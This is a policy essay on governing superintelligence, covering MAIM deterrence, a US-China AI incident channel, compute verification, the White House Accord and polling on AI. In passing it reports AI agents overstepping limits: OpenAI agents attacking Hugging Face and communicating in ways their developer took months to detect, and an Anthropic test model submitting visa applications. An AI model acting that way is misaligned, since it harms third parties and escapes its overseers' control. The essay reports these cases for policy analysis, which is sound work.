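*Superintelligence Strategy* offers a way to restrain rivals that don't trust each other. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that sees a rival bid for dominance would first spy on the project, then secretly corrupt its training runs, then openly attack its power supply, and as a last resort bomb its data centers. Since every state would expect this, none would make the bid. In the example above, sabotage lowers the payoff of 10 that a lone racer can expect. If that payoff falls below 8, a state does better to hold back when its rival does, even if AI itself is perfectly safe.

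They think something like this situation already exists, because large data centers are fragile and hard to hide. They want states to make it more stable by explaining in advance what would provoke an attack, building data centers away from cities, and accepting some inspection.

Critics doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, while MAIM requires a state to attack first because of what it thinks a rival's computers are about to do. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, a research institute, argued in 2025 that no clear threshold would tell a state when to act, and that strikes on data centers could start a wider war. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, pointed out that a decisive advance might be an algorithm, which satellites could not photograph. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja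 replied that projects of this size employ thousands of people, and that spies have uncovered better-guarded secrets.

The events of 2026 support the critics' point about thresholds. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which is close to what MAIM is supposed to deter. No government publicly threatened Anthropic's data centers. Chinese leaders may not have thought it was time to act, or may not have been thinking in these terms at all, and deterrence fails if one side doesn't know the other's limit.

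### The state visit and the hotline

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December, and AI came up each time. After the first meeting, in Beijing in May, the two governments agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, according to CGTN's *China and US agree to launch intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

Xi went to Washington in September. On the morning of 24 September, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", and he claimed that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that both countries had the "capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control. Roytburg (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump's officials were negotiating while he rejected guardrails in public. Bessent had met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York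 that week and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

On 26 September the US and Chinese governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold talks on AI in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In China's official account of their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump says "super intelligence" and Xi still says "artificial intelligence" (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

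A hotline could help in a case like the Hugging Face attack. If a swarm of American AI agents broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing might see it as an act of war, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. But the caller has to know what happened, and OpenAI took months to discover how its own agents were communicating. The other side also has to answer. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the AI channel or what would follow an alert. Bessent also expected the two sides to share methods for testing models (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

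After Shenzhen, Bessent announced an agreement on military AI. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that AI shouldn't act autonomously in "major military actions". The second version is much weaker because it would allow a drone to pick its own targets in a small operation. The Chinese account describes Xi asking for human control of AI in general but doesn't mention a military agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had made a narrower, clearer statement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

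Trade is easier to agree on than AI. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), Chen says both sides may prefer to start with farm goods and build trust from there. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### The UN and the British parliament

Other governments were more alarmed than Trump. On 21 September 2026, the day before his UN speech, the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell address, and Presidents Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland asked for stronger controls. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed all this on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but wanted binding measures,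 including licenses and a halt to recursive self-improvement.

On 23 September the Security Council heard from the companies. Amodei suggested starting with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then building ways for governments to check on one another. Altman said OpenAI had slowed down before and would do so again. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said his team had tried to use closed American models to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, but the models' safeguards blocked it, so it used an open Chinese model instead. Pakistan's delegation warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Many poorer countries share this concern, and if a treaty appealed only to rich countries, data centers could be built in countries that didn't join.

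The British parliamentarians who had joined the campaign for binding rules by December 2025 came from several parties and didn't all want the same thing. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, compared the danger of superintelligence to that of nuclear war and wanted international cooperation to prevent a race. Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister, wanted Britain to champion an international prohibition until people know how to contain such a system. Jonathan Berry, a former AI minister, preferred global rules for models above a certain level of power, with compulsory testing and off switches. Martha Lane Fox, who also sits in the House of Lords, contributed to the essays that question the arms race framing. Britain's government testers are respected, but the country has limited leverage because its best-known AI company, Google DeepMind, is American-owned.

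### What inspectors could check

Any agreement to hold back, including the one Amodei hopes for with authoritarian governments, depends on each side being able to catch the other cheating. That is easier with some weapons than with others. Missiles are big and come out of known factories, and under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet inspectors watched the gates of a factory in Utah for 13 years while Americans watched one in Votkinsk. Germ weapons are harder to detect because a laboratory that makes them can look like any other. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly employed tens of thousands of people on germ weapons after signing it.

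AI has something in common with both. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, which only a few factories can make, and enough electricity to show up in grid data. Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose limits that rely on these requirements. Under their proposal, anyone could keep 16 Nvidia H100s unmonitored. At a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, those 16 would need about five years to reach the proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ operations.

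A larger secret cluster would be a real problem. With 10,000 H100s, a cheat could train a model like DeepSeek's R1 in about 12 days, using perhaps 14 megawatts. An ordinary factory can use that much power, so satellite pictures might not reveal the cluster. Inspectors would do better to track chips from where they are made, and they would also have to account for chips that smugglers have already moved.

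Much of the most important AI development leaves less evidence. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles. Developing better algorithms takes only people and some computing power for experiments. A company can also improve an existing model with reinforcement learning, or use it to do AI research, in a data center that inspectors have approved for serving customers. To detect this, inspectors would need to see what the chips are doing, which requires either access to the company's secrets or chips that report how they are being used.

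Neither side would accept that easily. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained back doors, which the company denied. The regulators would presumably be more suspicious of a chip openly designed to report on them. A device that both countries helped to design might be acceptable, but nobody has one ready, and building one would take time.

The promise about military AI would be even harder to check. A weapon that waits for human approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other. Even an honest military could technically keep the promise by having a tired officer approve hundreds of targets an hour.

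Verification can be imperfect as long as it catches a cheat before the cheat gains a decisive advantage. If AI research keeps accelerating, that advantage will come sooner, leaving inspectors less time to notice a violation and governments less time to respond. Counting chips is also easiest while most of the good ones come from a few companies outside China. American export controls take advantage of this, but they also encourage China to build its own chip factories, and inspectors can't count those factories' output without China's permission.

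## Who should govern superintelligence

Even if inspectors could catch every violation, someone would have to write the rules and decide what happens to companies that break them. For this role, public figures have proposed the companies themselves, the president, legislatures, an international body, and the public voting directly. Their choices usually follow from how they describe the technology, as we would expect from Entman's account of framing.

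If AI is a race, the country needs speed, secrecy and a single commander, so the president seems the natural choice to govern it. If AI is a product, companies can answer to their customers, and to the courts when somebody gets hurt. If it is a danger that could cross every border, it calls for a treaty. If the problem is that a few people have too much power, voters should take some of it back. Legislatures suit almost any of these descriptions because they fund weapons and regulate products, which may be why people with very different worries all ask Congress for help.

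| Who would govern | AI described as | Power they would have | Prominent supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | A product | To set their own standards and choose their own auditors | Jensen Huang, David Sacks |
| The president | A race | To see models early, block them and prosecute | Donald Trump, Steve Bannon |
| Legislatures | A hazardous industry | To pass binding rules and set up an agency | Josh Hawley, Gavin Newsom, Dario Amodei |
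| An international body | A shared danger | To inspect and limit training everywhere | António Guterres, MIRI |
| The public | Concentrated power | To refuse permission to build | Signatories of the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* |

### The companies

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. Gold (2026) reports in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* that Zuckerberg had started thinking about such a pact at a state dinner the week before. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that he then wrote the draft. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but didn't sign.

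The accord's signatories declare that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (quoted in webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026). They promise four layers of controls and audits, each explained in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the government's Super Intelligence Force agreed on those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

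| Layer | Its job | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and make sure they don't hack other systems | Plan by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing |
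| Independent committee of the board | Receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

American carmakers also certify the safety of their own cars, but the government writes the standards and can order a recall. Under the accord, each company writes its own standards and picks its own auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's board. The published terms don't require the company to show anyone else the results or to hold back a model that fails. A board committee may also have limited independence. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg has long controlled a majority of shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors.

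Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. There is no penalty for breaking it, but a public promise can have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, and it has punished firms for breaking their own privacy policies. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that Trump did not include the commission when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

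The people in the room disagreed about what they had achieved. Sacks treated the accord as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei stressed that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei also told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race among companies would reduce the danger. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of a firm that sells AI audits complains of a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. Her question is a good one, although she has an obvious interest in the answer. Congress created a board to inspect the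 auditors of public companies in 2002, after accountants had approved the false accounts of the energy company Enron, but there is no equivalent board for AI auditors.

Before December, most activity under the accord was organizational. The Super Intelligence Force, whose leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*), first told companies to report and fix rogue behavior immediately, after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. Two days later the force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the force commissioned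 a report on AI risks and set up a working group on the accord, but its members didn't discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting. It is therefore unclear what would happen to a company that reported an incident late.

Voluntary promises have a mixed record. In July 2023 seven companies made similar promises to President Biden, recorded in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, and others joined later. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on whether they had publicly shown that they were keeping those promises. The average score was just over half, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, but outsiders could not tell.

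### Karpf's objection

Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, accepts that Amodei means well but thinks it is a mistake to let the industry design its own oversight. Amodei cited bank supervision as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Karpf answers that supervisors work inside banks only because the government requires it, and that banks cooperate because they fear fines.

He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He predicts that an evaluator working alongside its staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply for a job there, and that matching the salary would take money from the people invested in Anthropic. He expects something like the relationship between Enron and its accountants, Arthur Andersen. He quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says METR "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at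 Anthropic's discretion".

The best reply is that Amodei doesn't want the arrangement to stay voluntary. In November he asked for a federal law that would require companies to admit evaluators. A voluntary trial can begin while Congress debates, and evaluators can learn from it what to look for. METR also differs from Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. It says it takes no payment from companies for evaluating them, though it has accepted free computing, and it later criticized Anthropic's risk report and monitoring in public.

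But this reply largely concedes the point about enforcement. Anthropic decided which of METR's evidence to redact, and it could end METR's access at any time. A law could protect evaluators' access and let someone other than the company settle disputes over what to publish. Without such a law, the arrangement depends on Anthropic continuing to welcome criticism when the next model is ready and investors are waiting.

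### The president

Trump defends self-policing partly by arguing that models are too complex for an outsider to "come out and get into". But he has also claimed considerable power over them. Fortune (2026) reported that in May 2026 he canceled the signing of an order on frontier models because he disliked the text and didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. He signed a revised version on 2 June without a ceremony.

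The order sets up a voluntary framework that gives the government early access to the most capable models, which it shares with trusted partners to help them strengthen their cyber defenses. The order also states that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing (White House, 2026, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). Officials and the largest companies agreed on the framework in early August. Companies can submit a model for testing up to 30 days before they release it (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government kept the rules private, which annoyed smaller developers. Without seeing the rules, companies can't prepare for them and the public can't judge whether the tests are any good.

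The framework lets officials look at a model but gives them no power to block it. But in the same month as the order, the administration used export control law to block two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks. Congress wrote that law to keep weapons and sensitive technology from rivals, and even showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. The law also exempts most of the government's decisions under it from the usual court review of federal agencies. A president can therefore stop a model quickly, without asking Congress for a licensing system or convincing a judge that the danger is real.

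That speed would be valuable if a model were escaping its developer's control over a holiday weekend. The president also receives secret intelligence and, unlike a chief executive, has to win an election. But so much discretion makes safety depend on one person's opinion of the danger, which in Trump's case went from "hoax" to "too super" within about a month. Such discretion also lets a president punish critics. Trump has publicly attacked the head of the company whose models his administration blocked. The ban may have been justified, but outsiders can't easily check, and the next president could use the same power against a different company, or not use it at all.

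### Legislatures

A law is harder to change on a whim and applies to companies that would rather not sign anything. California has the best-known American example. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year before the accord, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must:

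- publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- report on those risks when they release a new frontier model;
- tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger;
- refrain from punishing employees who raise the alarm about a catastrophic risk.

The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, enough to pay two and a half new Anthropic employees for a year by Karpf's figure. SB 53 also lets a company decide most of what goes in its plan and doesn't let officials stop a release. But a company must follow the plan it publishes, which could make the White House Accord partly enforceable. If Meta or OpenAI included its accord promises in its California plan, the state's attorney general could sue it for breaking them.

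Governments elsewhere have stronger powers. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover and have dangerous models withdrawn from the European market.

Trump wants a single national policy and regards state laws as a burden on companies that are trying to beat China. On 11 December 2025, five months after the Senate refused to suspend state AI laws, he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome state laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that have them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so he needs courts to strike the laws down or Congress to override them. According to the summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), the White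 House proposed in 2026 that Congress override state AI laws without creating a new regulator.

His argument for uniformity is reasonable, since fifty different testing systems would cost a great deal and a developer can't easily train one model for Texas and another for California. But that argument supports a good federal law, and removing the state laws before Congress passes one would leave nothing in their place. Duball found Congress still at an impasse in late September. House Speaker Mike Johnson said then that technology had already "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of a House task force on AI, which were less than two years old.

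As Johnson's remark suggests, the greatest difficulty with relying on legislatures is that they may take longer to pass a law than companies take to build several generations of models. Legislators usually deal with this by setting a goal and letting an agency update the details. The agency then needs experts whom AI companies also want to hire, so Karpf's question about salaries applies to the government too. Courts can partly make up for the delay by applying old laws to new harms, though they usually can't award damages until the harm has occurred. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The plaintiffs rely on a California law against computer fraud and reject the defense that the agents acted on their own.

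### An international body

In *Governance of superintelligence*, published in May 2023, OpenAI leaders Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever made one of the first detailed proposals for an international regulator. They wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. The agency could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. More than three years before Amodei's call for pacing, they also suggested that governments might agree to limit how much frontier AI could improve each year. But they didn't want to stop development, which they thought would require something like global surveillance and might fail even then.

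Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said the following month that he favored an AI agency modeled on the IAEA. In November 2023, the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England, produced a declaration focused on safety, with 28 signatories. Governments then became less enthusiastic. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, they endorsed "industry-led voluntary measures", a change that MeriTalk considers in line with the Trump administration's views.

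The proposals of late 2026 differ mainly in how much power a new body would have. Amodei would start with narrow bans that every country could accept, the Future of Life Institute wants licenses, and MIRI proposes a coalition that could forbid large training runs. Altman and Brockman's November proposal starts with limits that the labs agree on among themselves. China's new cooperation organization already has members, but it has no power to close data centers in the United States.

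The comparison with the IAEA fails because an AI agency would need to inspect different countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, and the IAEA spends most of its effort checking that other countries don't build them. An AI agency would have to start with the most powerful countries, the United States and China, because their companies are building frontier models. If it copied the IAEA and referred violations to the Security Council, either country could veto any punishment.

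The United States tried to solve this problem in 1946, when it proposed that a UN authority own the world's dangerous atomic facilities and that no country be able to veto penalties. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the system was working. China could object in the same way to an AI treaty that froze an American lead. An agreement in which the United States and China inspected each other would avoid some of these difficulties, and Washington and Moscow later controlled many of their missiles that way. But a two-country agreement would leave everyone else with little say over a technology that might kill them too. A formal treaty would also need the votes of two-thirds of the US senators present.

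### The public

A few companies now decide whether to build superintelligence, much as they would decide on any other investment. Signatories of the 2025 statement want a scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in" before it is built. Requiring both is sensible, because scientists can estimate how likely a machine is to escape control but have no special authority on whether people want to live alongside it.

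Polls can measure public support quickly, but their results can depend on whether the question mentions cancer cures or extinction, and they aren't binding. The United States has no national referendum, but California lets citizens put laws on the ballot, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia are all headquartered there. A state vote could therefore affect most of the signatories of the White House Accord, unless they moved their training elsewhere or Congress overrode the result.

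Ireland used a slower method to decide whether to change its constitution on abortion. In 2016 and 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens, chosen at random to resemble the population, spent five weekends hearing experts and advocates before it recommended the change. Parliament put the question to a referendum in 2018, and 66% voted in favor. An assembly on superintelligence could give ordinary people time to understand the subject and could settle the wording of a proposal before anybody spent money on advertising. The assembly would matter only if a legislature promised to act on the result.

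AI companies have sought public input on a smaller question, how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot, and OpenAI paid ten teams to test ways of gathering public opinion. These experiments suggest that people can give useful answers about a model's behavior. But the companies chose the questions, which didn't include whether to build the next model, and kept the right to ignore the answers.

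Voters have occasionally rejected a powerful technology even after it was paid for. In 1978, Austrians voted 50.5% to 49.5% against switching on a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, and it never opened. A slightly different turnout would have started the reactor with almost half the voters opposed. That would not have been strong buy-in, so a vote on superintelligence would need a higher threshold and probably a second vote later. The Austrian vote also applied only to Austria, and in 1986 fallout from the reactor explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, contaminated Austrian farmland.

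## Whether these framings change opinion and policy

Americans have not been offered a vote on superintelligence, as Austrians were on their nuclear reactor, so people who want to speak for the public quote polls. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI worries them and that it is moving too fast. It is harder to tell whether talk of a race, abundance or extinction caused those opinions or led any government to act.

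### What Americans tell pollsters

The most direct poll on superintelligence comes from the Future of Life Institute, which wants to prohibit it. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), published three days before the institute's statement, reports that 64% of US adults think nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% support fast, unregulated development. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, reaching them by text message and through a panel.

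The full results, in the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), show that the 64% combines two groups. Thirty percent of respondents want superhuman AI never to exist, as Sanders and Casar do. The other 34% would allow it once somebody had confirmed it was safe, which is closer to the institute's own position.

The 5% figure counts only people who chose "as quickly as possible". A larger group, 16%, were content with development under current conditions, including roughly 11% who would leave it to normal business processes. In Hardin's press release, Max Tegmark described the result as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His 95% includes that 11%, even though normal business in this industry is a race.

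Before answering, respondents read that Meta and OpenAI intended to build superhuman AI, and that many researchers thought it might arrive within months or even weeks of expert-level AI. They also read about enormous benefits and extreme risks. Such a briefing helps people who have never thought about the subject, but it means the poll measures opinion after people have read a campaign group's description. Some respondents probably also misread the questions. Twenty-three percent called the potential extinction of humanity a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI. A few may have meant it, but confusion over the double negative is a more likely explanation.

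Pollsters who aren't campaigning on AI have found similar unease. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. The survey drew on a randomly recruited panel, ran from 24 to 28 September 2026, and had a margin of error of 2.9 points. By coincidence the main figure is again 64%, this time for the share who think AI is developing too quickly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that about eight in ten call it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half say the same about competing with China, even though Trump had spent that month telling Americans that whoever wins AI wins.

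The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", the most quoted result of the autumn. When asked to choose, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. The poll also found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published twelve days earlier, also found that more people preferred slowing down to stopping. If Americans mean what Amodei means by slowing down, most are therefore nearer to his position than to Trump's or Yudkowsky's.

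### How the question moves the answer

Max Roser distrusts single polls, and compared five in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026). He used only surveys that recruit people at random and left out panels that anyone can join. One such open panel found that a fifth of young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth, while a random sample found 3%. All five surveys found more people negative about AI than positive, but the size of each group depended heavily on which answers were offered. The Pew Research Center lets people say they are equally concerned and excited, and 37% did, while only 9% were mainly excited. In March, Quinnipiac offered no middle answer when it asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 34% said more good. An executive and a critic could therefore quote accurate figures for public enthusiasm that differ nearly fourfold.

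Questions about extinction vary just as much. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared in the same month as Quinnipiac's 73%. Yet Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that when the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters that summer, only 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction. These results are compatible, because someone who puts the chance at 2% can be very concerned and still not call it likely. More sobering for campaigners, just 6% of those voters named AI as one of their two most important issues.

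The choice of verb matters particularly in questions about prohibitions. In an experiment published in 1941, Donald Rugg put two versions of a question to comparable groups of Americans. Of those with an opinion, 54% thought the United States should "forbid" public speeches against democracy, while 75% thought it should not "allow" them, which is the same policy. A proposal to "ban" superintelligence could easily get less support in a poll than a statement that companies "should not be allowed" to build it.

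People also agree with proposals that can't all be carried out. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 73% backed slow, heavily regulated development and 64% backed an immediate pause. Among people who use AI every day, 39% supported unrestricted development. Respondents judged each proposal separately, so they could say yes to several. Forced-choice questions prevent this, but their results depend on which options the pollster includes. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that voters chose mandatory safety standards over every other option, but the options were written by the AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation.

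Most respondents have rejected the race argument when pollsters included it in the question. In December 2025 a Fox News poll found that eight in ten voters favored careful development to manage the risks, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). But few people object to care, so a harder test would ask whether they would still want it if China took the lead as a result. Quinnipiac came closer by asking people to choose between safety and staying at the forefront of innovation. Safety was the choice of 81%, and innovation of 14%, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

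### Has anyone changed the public's mind?

If leaders' words moved public opinion, we might expect opinion to shift when those words changed. The best long-term data comes from the Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), which tracks how people feel about the growing use of AI in daily life.

| Year | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
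|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all the change came in 2023, when the two open letters were published and tens of millions of Americans first tried ChatGPT or read about it. It is therefore unclear from the series whether the warnings or the product caused the change. The totals barely moved over the next three years of warnings, promises and talk of a race.

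Opinion also seems to have changed little in September 2026. In February, 63% of adults told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In late September, after Amodei's essay, Coxon's resignation and Trump's "hoax" posts, AP-NORC found 64%. The questions differed, because Pew offered a "not sure" option, which 16% chose. But Quinnipiac, which repeated its question, found 53% expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, cited a Politico poll from that September as evidence that Americans believed the AI leaders' warnings. A single poll can't show this, because it has no earlier result to compare with and doesn't establish where people's fears came from.

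The totals don't show how liberals and conservatives have diverged. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Warnings of extinction may therefore have persuaded liberals but not conservatives.

### What experiments can show

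Experiments are better evidence than trends of whether a message changes opinion, because researchers randomly assign who sees which message. The strongest experimental study of AI framing, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), tests the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. It reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias. In every condition, people worried much more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

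This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, but it measures reactions to a few headlines, and most people hear about AI for months from many sources. In the University of Zurich release, Hoes said only that attention to long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. A person can worry about both, but a parliamentary committee with time for six hearings has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction between individuals and institutions, and leaves open whether extinction talk steers funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) adds that critics need to show both that the talk had a given effect, such as more investment in AI, and that this effect drew attention from present harms. The first is uncertain in the case of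 investment, because ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the talk.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships and mental health. They argue that extinction is hard to picture and unpleasant to think about. Some of them work for organizations that run campaigns, so they have a practical interest in knowing which messages work and perhaps a stake in this particular result. The finding agrees with Hoes and Gilardi's result and with the midterms, in which electric bills mattered more than superintelligence. But voters who respond to a message about jobs may want retraining or a tax on automation, neither of which would stop a dangerous system.

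The most relevant experiment on the race framing predates the current AI boom. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults and randomly gave some of them a short text about AI competition with China. One text urged the United States to stay ahead, another warned of the dangers of an arms race, and a third appealed to common humanity. Everyone then rated two statements, one favoring out-investing China in military AI and the other favoring cooperating with it to avoid an arms race. People who had read the warning agreed more with cooperation than with investment. The other groups, including those who had read the nationalist text, agreed with both about equally. Most Americans evidently saw no contradiction between racing and cooperating unless they had been warned about an arms race. They might answer differently now, after eight years of chip controls and speeches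 about winning the AI race.

### The party and the messenger

Voters often take their opinions from politicians they already trust. Trump has given researchers an unusual chance to study this because he has taken both sides of so many issues. In a 2017 survey, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some people that Trump held a liberal position on a policy and told others that he held a conservative one. Strong Republicans, and people who knew little about politics, tended to move toward whichever position they were told he held. If that holds for AI, Trump could persuade his supporters with either "hoax" or "too super."

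The polls are consistent with some effect of this kind. In a YouGov (2026) survey at the turn of May and June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of five points. In the AP-NORC survey, days after Trump's posts, the figures were 76% and 54%, a gap of 22 points. That increase is too large for sampling error to explain, though differences between the two pollsters might explain part of it. Amodei and Sanders had also been urging caution between those dates, which could have shifted Democrats' views regardless of what Trump said. In YouGov's longer series, liberals' views shifted and conservatives' did not, which suggests that Trump may have kept his supporters from becoming more worried rather than made them less worried. Most Republicans still said AI was advancing too quickly in the week after he called the danger a hoax.

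The parties also differ in how strongly they worry. In mid-September, 53% of Democrats but 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026)). Bannon and Sanders would find it harder to stay allied if worry about AI became associated with being a Democrat, as worry about the climate did.

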